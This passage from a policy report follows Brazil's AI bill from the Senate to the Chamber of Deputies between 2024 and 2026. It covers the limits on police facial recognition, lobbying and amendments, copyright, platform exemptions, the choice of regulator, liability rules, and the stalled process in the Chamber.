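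The comparison with Europe supports Picolo and LAPIN. The EU also prohibits live biometric identification by police with exceptions, but the exceptions Negri and Winter describe are narrower. Police may look for a suspect only if the offence is on a short list of serious crimes and carries a maximum sentence of at least four years. They must also assess the effects on fundamental rights and register the system, although registration can wait in an emergency.

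In *Artificial Intelligence*, the law firm Campos Thomaz (2025) lists the Senate's prohibitions, which include autonomous weapons and the analysis of personality to assess the likelihood of crime, but not emotion recognition or analytic crime studies. The Senate's version therefore bans individual crime scores, as LAPIN wanted. The EU's ban on such scores is narrower in one respect, because it applies only when police rely exclusively on a person's profile or personality traits.

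The Senate's wording may also be stricter on businesses than on the police. All four exceptions concern criminal justice or people in danger. They don't obviously cover a shopping centre that wants to recognise known shoplifters at the door or a football club that wants to keep out banned fans.

By December 2024 at least one coalition member was asking for less than a full ban. Fernandes told Brasil de Fato that facial recognition should be limited to cases with a legal basis and a judge's permission, which is close to what Pacheco's Article 15 had required.

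### A match at carnival

Imagine that a camera at a street carnival matches a dancer with a man who escaped while awaiting trial for robbery.

Under the 2023 bill, the police could not have run the camera without a specific federal law. Even with such a law, they would have needed a judge's permission connected to this man's prosecution, and a general search for everyone on the wanted list would hardly have qualified. An officer would also have had to review the match before approaching the dancer.

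Under LAPIN's proposal, the camera would be illegal even if a judge authorised it. The police could still arrest the man if an officer recognised him. But if someone were stabbed that night, detectives could not use facial recognition on the recordings the next morning to identify the attacker.

Under the Senate text, the police could use the camera because they are trying to recapture a fugitive. They would not need a new court order, and they could scan everyone else at the carnival while looking for him. If the dancer was not the fugitive, his protection would depend largely on when and how carefully the officers checked the match.

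LAPIN's position is hardest to defend when police are using the camera to look for a lost child. The 2023 bill would have allowed the search with a law and a court order, and the Senate text allows it without either. LAPIN's clause has no exception for missing people, so it would block the search if a court regarded the search as a public security activity. LAPIN could have answered that police would still have to scan the whole crowd, and that they will soon use a system installed to find children to look for other people. That is a serious risk, but a parent might reasonably accept it.

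### The Chamber's rapporteur and the case for the cameras

In late 2025 Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the Chamber's rapporteur, called the Senate's text "too restrictive" and said it would not be possible to restrict facial recognition because this would affect essential sectors such as public security. The quotation comes from a statement by his opponents, which Transparência Brasil published on 18 December 2025.

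Public authorities have adopted the cameras partly in the hope of identifying criminals and finding missing people more easily. The argument for using them is strongest for fugitives, because a judge has already ordered the arrest and no officer can memorise thousands of faces. Before the Bastos case, police in Sergipe had reportedly used their system to detain more than ten people.

Supporters can also point out that people are bad at recognising faces. Negri and Winter cite 90 wrongful arrests between 2011 and 2020 that were based on photographic identification, not necessarily by AI, and 81% of those identified were Black. Banning the software would not fix that problem. A fair assessment would therefore compare the cameras' errors with those of witnesses and officers, but it would also have to count the millions of people the cameras scan whom no witness would have examined.

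The coalition and the campaign replied that the Senate text was already too loose because its exceptions cover every current police use in Brazil and exempt them from the bill's governance rules. They argued that scanning everyone against criminal databases treats the whole population as suspects and so violates the presumption of innocence. They also said police must still follow the data protection law's basic principles despite its exemption for public security, a view the ANPD had taken in 2023.

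They also objected to the cost. By their account, Bahia has spent 600 million reais on facial recognition since 2019, and São Paulo's Smart Sampa system costs about 10 million a month. The public defenders and CESeC estimated public investment at no less than 160 million reais, based on answers from 23 of the 27 states and the federal district. These totals cannot cover the same spending. Even a reliable total would not show whether the money was well spent unless police also published how many correct arrests the cameras led to, and for which crimes.

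In this statement, the groups no longer asked for a complete ban. They wanted Ribeiro to add controls and limits to the bill, along with impact assessments, independent studies and public consultation before any new facial recognition policy. They had asked Gomes for more in May 2024, but the rapporteur now wanted fewer restrictions. *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (Lins, 2026) reports that the Chamber was still drafting its text in June 2026.

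Deputies also took up a separate bill on facial recognition cameras, PL 1828/23 by Rodrigo Gambale. The version before the Chamber in July 2026 would allow facial recognition in stations, train carriages, public streets and public buildings. It would require transparency, data security and respect for fundamental rights, according to Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara pode votar projeto que regulamenta uso de câmeras de reconhecimento facial* (2026). A search for a missing person would need a formal request from a relative or a competent authority, a fixed time limit and records that auditors could check.

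That version also prohibited mass surveillance, but the effect of the ban depends on whether the term covers a camera that examines every passenger in a busy metro station. If it does, the bill prohibits a use it was meant to allow. Otherwise, the ban will do little for the people LAPIN wanted to protect.

Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 1828, de 2023* (2026) shows that the Senate received PL 1828 from the Chamber and registered it on 1 September 2026. Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026) reported that the Chamber was still discussing the general AI bill a month later. Pacheco's original Article 15 would have made police wait for a specific federal law, and PL 1828 might have been that law. Because the Senate dropped this requirement, Congress could pass two sets of rules for the same cameras and leave judges to decide which one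 applies.

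## Lobbying, amendments and the votes in Congress, 2024 to 2026

Facial recognition was only one of the disputes in the Senate committee. Companies, unions, artists and ministries also wanted changes to the bill, and the rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, rewrote it repeatedly between April and December 2024.

### Eight months of drafts

Gomes offered his April text as a preliminary draft. According to the Senado Federal log, he filed his first formal report on 7 June and another on 18 June, when two senators asked for more time to study it. Senators had proposed 99 amendments by then. The committee held hearings from 1 to 3 July, and Gomes read out a new version on 4 July.

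The committee was due to vote on 9 July. Gomes had just made the rules less strict, according to Congresso em Foco's *Presidente de comissão quer empurrar regulamentação de inteligência artificial*. The committee's chair, Carlos Viana, still refused to hold the vote. He wanted senators to clarify the text point by point and preferred to wait until after the municipal elections in October. Senator Marcos Rogério, of the opposition Liberal Party, had also filed two requests for a delay.

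The committee held only one more hearing, on 4 September, about self-regulation and good practice. Brasil de Fato reported that Gomes presented another version on 28 November, which he said balanced fundamental rights with technological development. Senators filed 48 more amendments on 2 and 3 December, and the committee put off its vote by two days.

On 5 December the government and the opposition reached a deal. They had disagreed over passages that required AI systems to respect "information integrity" and counter disinformation, and Gomes removed some of the disputed wording, according to Brasil de Fato. The committee then approved the bill by a symbolic vote, in which the chair declares the result without recording how each senator voted. The committee accepted 27 amendments in full and nearly 60 in part.

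The full Senate approved the bill on 10 December, also by a symbolic vote. Senators had filed 45 more amendments, of which 14 were withdrawn by their author. Gomes recommended rejecting the other 31. The Liberal Party, the Progressives and the governing Workers' Party had each asked for a separate vote on an amendment, but none took place. Four senators declared themselves against the bill: Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Magno Malta and Hamilton Mourão, a former vice-president of Brazil. Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026) later wrongly called the vote unanimous. The level of support is unknown because the votes were not counted.

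### Fewer rights against ordinary systems

The Senate narrowed the rights that covered every AI system, which LAPIN had valued most in the bill. The bill still gives everyone the right to know that they are dealing with an AI system, and the rights to privacy and non-discrimination. But the rights to an explanation, to contest a decision and to have a human review it now apply only to high-risk systems.

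This answers Marcela Mattiuzzo's complaint about harmless systems, but it creates the gap LAPIN had warned about. For example, the nurse misidentified as a thief in a news summary can no longer demand an explanation.

A system's classification therefore matters more than it did in 2023, but the Senate also made classification less reliable. Pacheco's bill required suppliers to assess the risk of every system before putting it on the market, and the Senate made this preliminary assessment a voluntary good practice. A company that skips it may never learn that it is required to give people an explanation. At the eleventh hearing in the Chamber, a speaker asked deputies to make a simplified version of the assessment compulsory, with the method to be decided within two years, according to a summary by the Câmara dos Deputados.

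### The high-risk list and the platforms

Companies also cared about whether regulators could add to the list. The newsroom Núcleo investigated this dispute in Rainforest Journalism Fund's *How Conflicts Between the Executive and Big Techs Shaped Brazil’s AI Regulation* (2024). The National Confederation of Industry (CNI) and technology companies wanted oversight to cover only the risks named in the law and to focus on how people use AI rather than on how developers build it. President Lula's government officially wanted regulators to be able to add new uses as the technology changed, though its industry ministry argued that investors needed more certainty.

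A closed list would tell a start-up in advance which duties it had, but Congress would need to pass a new law each time a dangerous use appeared, and this bill had already taken more than a year. Gomes rejected the proposals from CNI and the industry ministry. LAPIN had wanted the same kind of flexibility for the bill's prohibitions.

Gomes gave way on online platforms. His 2024 drafts had added to the high-risk list the systems that select, recommend and distribute content on services such as YouTube and TikTok, but he then accepted an amendment from Marcos Rogério that took them out. Based on the Senate log, he seems to have accepted it between 3 and 5 December, when the only change to his list of accepted amendments was the addition of Rogério's number 157.

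It is less clear how much the platforms gained. Núcleo reported that their systems were no longer classed as high-risk, in which case users would still have the bill's general rights. Reporters Without Borders, the press-freedom organisation, described a much larger exemption. It said the Senate had excluded content moderation and recommendation from the law's scope and left them to possible future legislation.

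For LAPIN this was more a missed gain than a defeat, because Pacheco's 2023 list had also left out recommendation systems. But LAPIN had wanted auditors to test these systems for bias, and a regulator has less reason to audit systems that carry no special duties.

### Workers, the regulator and liability

The Senate kept software that screens job applicants or evaluates workers on the high-risk list, so a driver who got a bad rating from an app could ask for an explanation. Beyond that, the text mostly directs public authorities to draw up guidelines with the labour ministry on job losses, training and collective bargaining. This falls short of what Picolo asked for in 2023, because an explanation doesn't give drivers a say in how the app rates them.

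LAPIN did much better on the regulator. Pacheco had left the choice to the government, but the Senate named the ANPD as coordinator of a national system for AI regulation and governance (SIA), in which sector agencies keep their powers. This is close to what Picolo described to the senators. The ANPD had been an *autarquia* since 2022, so it already had the legal form LAPIN wanted. LAPIN's other condition was more money and expert staff, which depends on later budgets.

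The Senate also dropped the liability rule that LAPIN had criticised. Under its text, the consumer code and the Civil Code govern liability. Judges must consider how autonomous and how risky the system was, and must shift the burden of proof to the company if the victim is in a weak position or the system's workings make proof too difficult.

This change removes LAPIN's main worry, that the AI law would weaken existing protection. Adriana Rollo had also wanted to rely on existing law, but to benefit companies. The change therefore fits demands from both sides, and neither can claim sole credit for it. The disadvantage is that the nurse and the publisher of the news summary would both have to wait for a judge to decide which rule applied.

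### Copyright and the industry's case

Pacheco's 2023 text contained little on copyright. It let research and news organisations, museums, archives and libraries analyse protected works by computer under certain conditions. The Senate's version gave authors and artists much more protection. It would require developers to disclose which protected works they had used for training, allow owners to refuse permission, and require commercial developers to pay. Research institutions, libraries and museums working without a commercial aim would keep an exemption.

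Many of the Senate amendments would have let companies train models on online content without paying for it. In the week before the final vote, a group of business associations, including the Brazilian Software Companies Association (ABES), warned that the copyright rules "could make AI development in Brazil unfeasible". Their argument is serious because a large model is trained on millions of works, many with owners who are hard to find, and a company that must negotiate over them in Brazil can train its model in another country. Training abroad could be harder for small Brazilian developers than for Google.

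But "unfeasible" is a prediction, and the cost depends mostly on details the bill leaves for later, such as the size of the payments and who collects them. Singers and writers could reply that a company selling a product made from their work should pay for that work, as it pays for computers and electricity. The senators kept the payment rule. According to *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026), it was still in the text in November 2026.

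The industry's argument about legal certainty has lasted longer. In May 2026 Jornal Empresas & Negócios published a critique arguing that a law meant to make the rules predictable could have the opposite effect. The Senate text is open to this criticism where it leaves liability to judges and lets regulators extend the high-risk list. The complaint makes less sense for copyright, where the alternative is years of lawsuits over whether training on protected works is legal.

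Copyright was not one of the four subjects Picolo raised in her testimony, so its success in the Senate says little about LAPIN's influence.

### How strong the evidence of lobbying is

Núcleo found that technology companies worked on this bill mainly through associations, law firms and established lobbying groups. They had opposed an earlier bill on disinformation more openly, sometimes under their own names. CNI took its proposals to the industry ministry and directly to the Senate. The ministry confirmed this and said the proposals "were not fully accepted". Rafael Zanatta, a director of the research group Data Privacy Brasil, told Núcleo that CNI had significant influence on the bill.

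The more serious allegation is that companies wrote amendments for senators to file. Núcleo's sources in the Senate called this "common knowledge", but its reporters published no draft that a company had given a senator. They asked the Senate for the names of outside visitors from 3 to 5 December, when Gomes made his last concessions. The Senate refused, saying the data protection law covers visitors' names, although the Chamber answers similar requests.

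Reporters Without Borders blamed the exclusion of recommendation systems on pressure from technology companies and far-right parties. Its statement does not establish whether Picolo or LAPIN agreed. This explanation is plausible because the platforms benefited directly and the change came at the last moment. But opposition senators had their own reason to want the exclusion, since they feared that the rules on recommendation and information integrity would lead to censorship. Gomes needed a deal with them to pass the bill without a fight. Núcleo reported that company lobbying had amplified their fears, which is probably right, but nobody has shown that they would have voted differently without the lobbying.

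The government may also be partly responsible. A commentary in Brasil de Fato on the text of 28 November accused the government of helping to dismantle a proposal that could have made Brazil a global model, only days after Lula called for AI governance at the G20 summit.

In the Senate log of the July and September 2024 hearings, 15 of the 32 speakers represented companies or business associations, including Google, ABES, CNI and the banking federation. Three spoke for press-freedom, transparency or digital-rights groups, including Paula Guedes for the coalition. One represented a trade union federation, and four were artists or headed artists' associations. Nobody from LAPIN was listed.

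The imbalance was greatest on 1 July, in the session on classifying risk. Six of the seven speakers came from business and none from a rights group, so the senators heard mostly business concerns about the high-risk list. But speaking time did not decide every dispute. Four artists were on the winning side over copyright, against many more business speakers, and CNI failed to close the list despite speaking twice.

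Businesses therefore won the exclusion of recommendation systems but lost on copyright and the closed list. They also benefited from the narrower rights and the voluntary risk assessment, but the available evidence does not show who secured those changes. These changes may well matter more to ordinary people than the platform amendment, which received most of the attention.

### The Chamber takes over

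On 6 May 2025, Hugo Motta, the president of the Chamber, announced a special committee on the bill (Congresso em Foco, 2025). He chose Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur and Luísa Canziani as chair. Canziani had written the Chamber's version of PL 21/2020, which LAPIN had opposed. As chair, she controlled the meetings, but Ribeiro would write the text.

The committee planned to hold hearings until September, then write a report and vote on it. In its *Plano de Trabalho* (Câmara dos Deputados, 2025), it promised panels with a balance of views. Data Privacy Brasil (2025) counted 12 hearings between 20 May and 30 September. At the eleventh, a speaker recommended sector agencies alongside a central regulator. Picolo had defended this idea two years earlier, and it was still under discussion even though the Senate had adopted it.

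One reason was a legal weakness in the Senate's version. Brazil's Constitution lets only the president propose laws that create federal executive bodies or give them new duties, so a court could strike down the ANPD's new role if it rested on a senator's bill. The government sent Congress a separate bill to create the SIA, and Ribeiro said in December 2025 that he would incorporate it into his text. This mattered to LAPIN because without a valid regulator, there would be nobody to carry out the bill's audits and penalties.

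Ribeiro had also said he would put the bill to a vote before the end-of-year recess, but the committee finished 2025 without voting on it. Specialists told Correio Braziliense (2025) that there had not been enough time to settle the details, including the use of AI in the 2026 elections, and that the courts might have to fill the gap. In January 2026 CGI.br, the committee that steers Brazil's internet policy, stressed that AI rules were urgent in its *Nota pública sobre o atual debate em torno da regulação* (2026).

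On 9 June 2026 Motta ruled out a vote that week. According to Lins, his reasons were that Ribeiro had not finished his report, other business was blocking the Chamber's agenda, and the deputies still had to talk to the Senate. Without those talks, the deputies could spend weeks on amendments that the Senate, which has the final say, would then reject.

By mid-July the vote had been delayed until after the October general elections. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) noted that companies meanwhile had to follow the electoral court's strict requirements. Bitencourt's *Marco Legal da IA deve avançar no Congresso após eleições* (2026) reported that relations between Lula and the Senate's president, Davi Alcolumbre, were bad, and that Motta saw no use in hurrying until they improved.

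These reports suggest that the bill stalled over politics between the two houses and the government at least as much as over its content. Lobbying may have contributed, but none of Motta's explanations depends on it.

The bill has also become harder to handle. By 1 October 2026, the Chamber had attached 37 other proposals to it, according to Senado Notícias. Copyright remained in dispute. At a Senate debate in August, specialists and government representatives called for a law that would protect journalism and authors without blocking innovation, according to Senado Notícias' *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate* (2026).

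At the start of December 2026 the bill was still in the Chamber, with no sign of a final report from Ribeiro or a date for a vote. On 3 December he was at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for a panel on the legal aspects of AI, according to PB Agora's *Nos EUA, Aguinaldo Ribeiro defende Brasil como referência no cenário global* (2026). That week the Chamber passed a different technology bill. Vilanova (2026) explains in *Câmara aprova PL que permite regulação das big techs no Brasil* that it is meant to increase competition and stop large platforms from favouring their own products. Because that bill deals with competition, it would not replace the duties that the Senate dropped for recommendation systems.

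The deputies' term ends on 31 January 2027. Under the Chamber's rules, a bill from the Senate stays active when the legislature changes, but its special committee ceases to exist. If the Chamber has not voted by then, its new president will have to decide how to restart work on the bill and may choose a different rapporteur.
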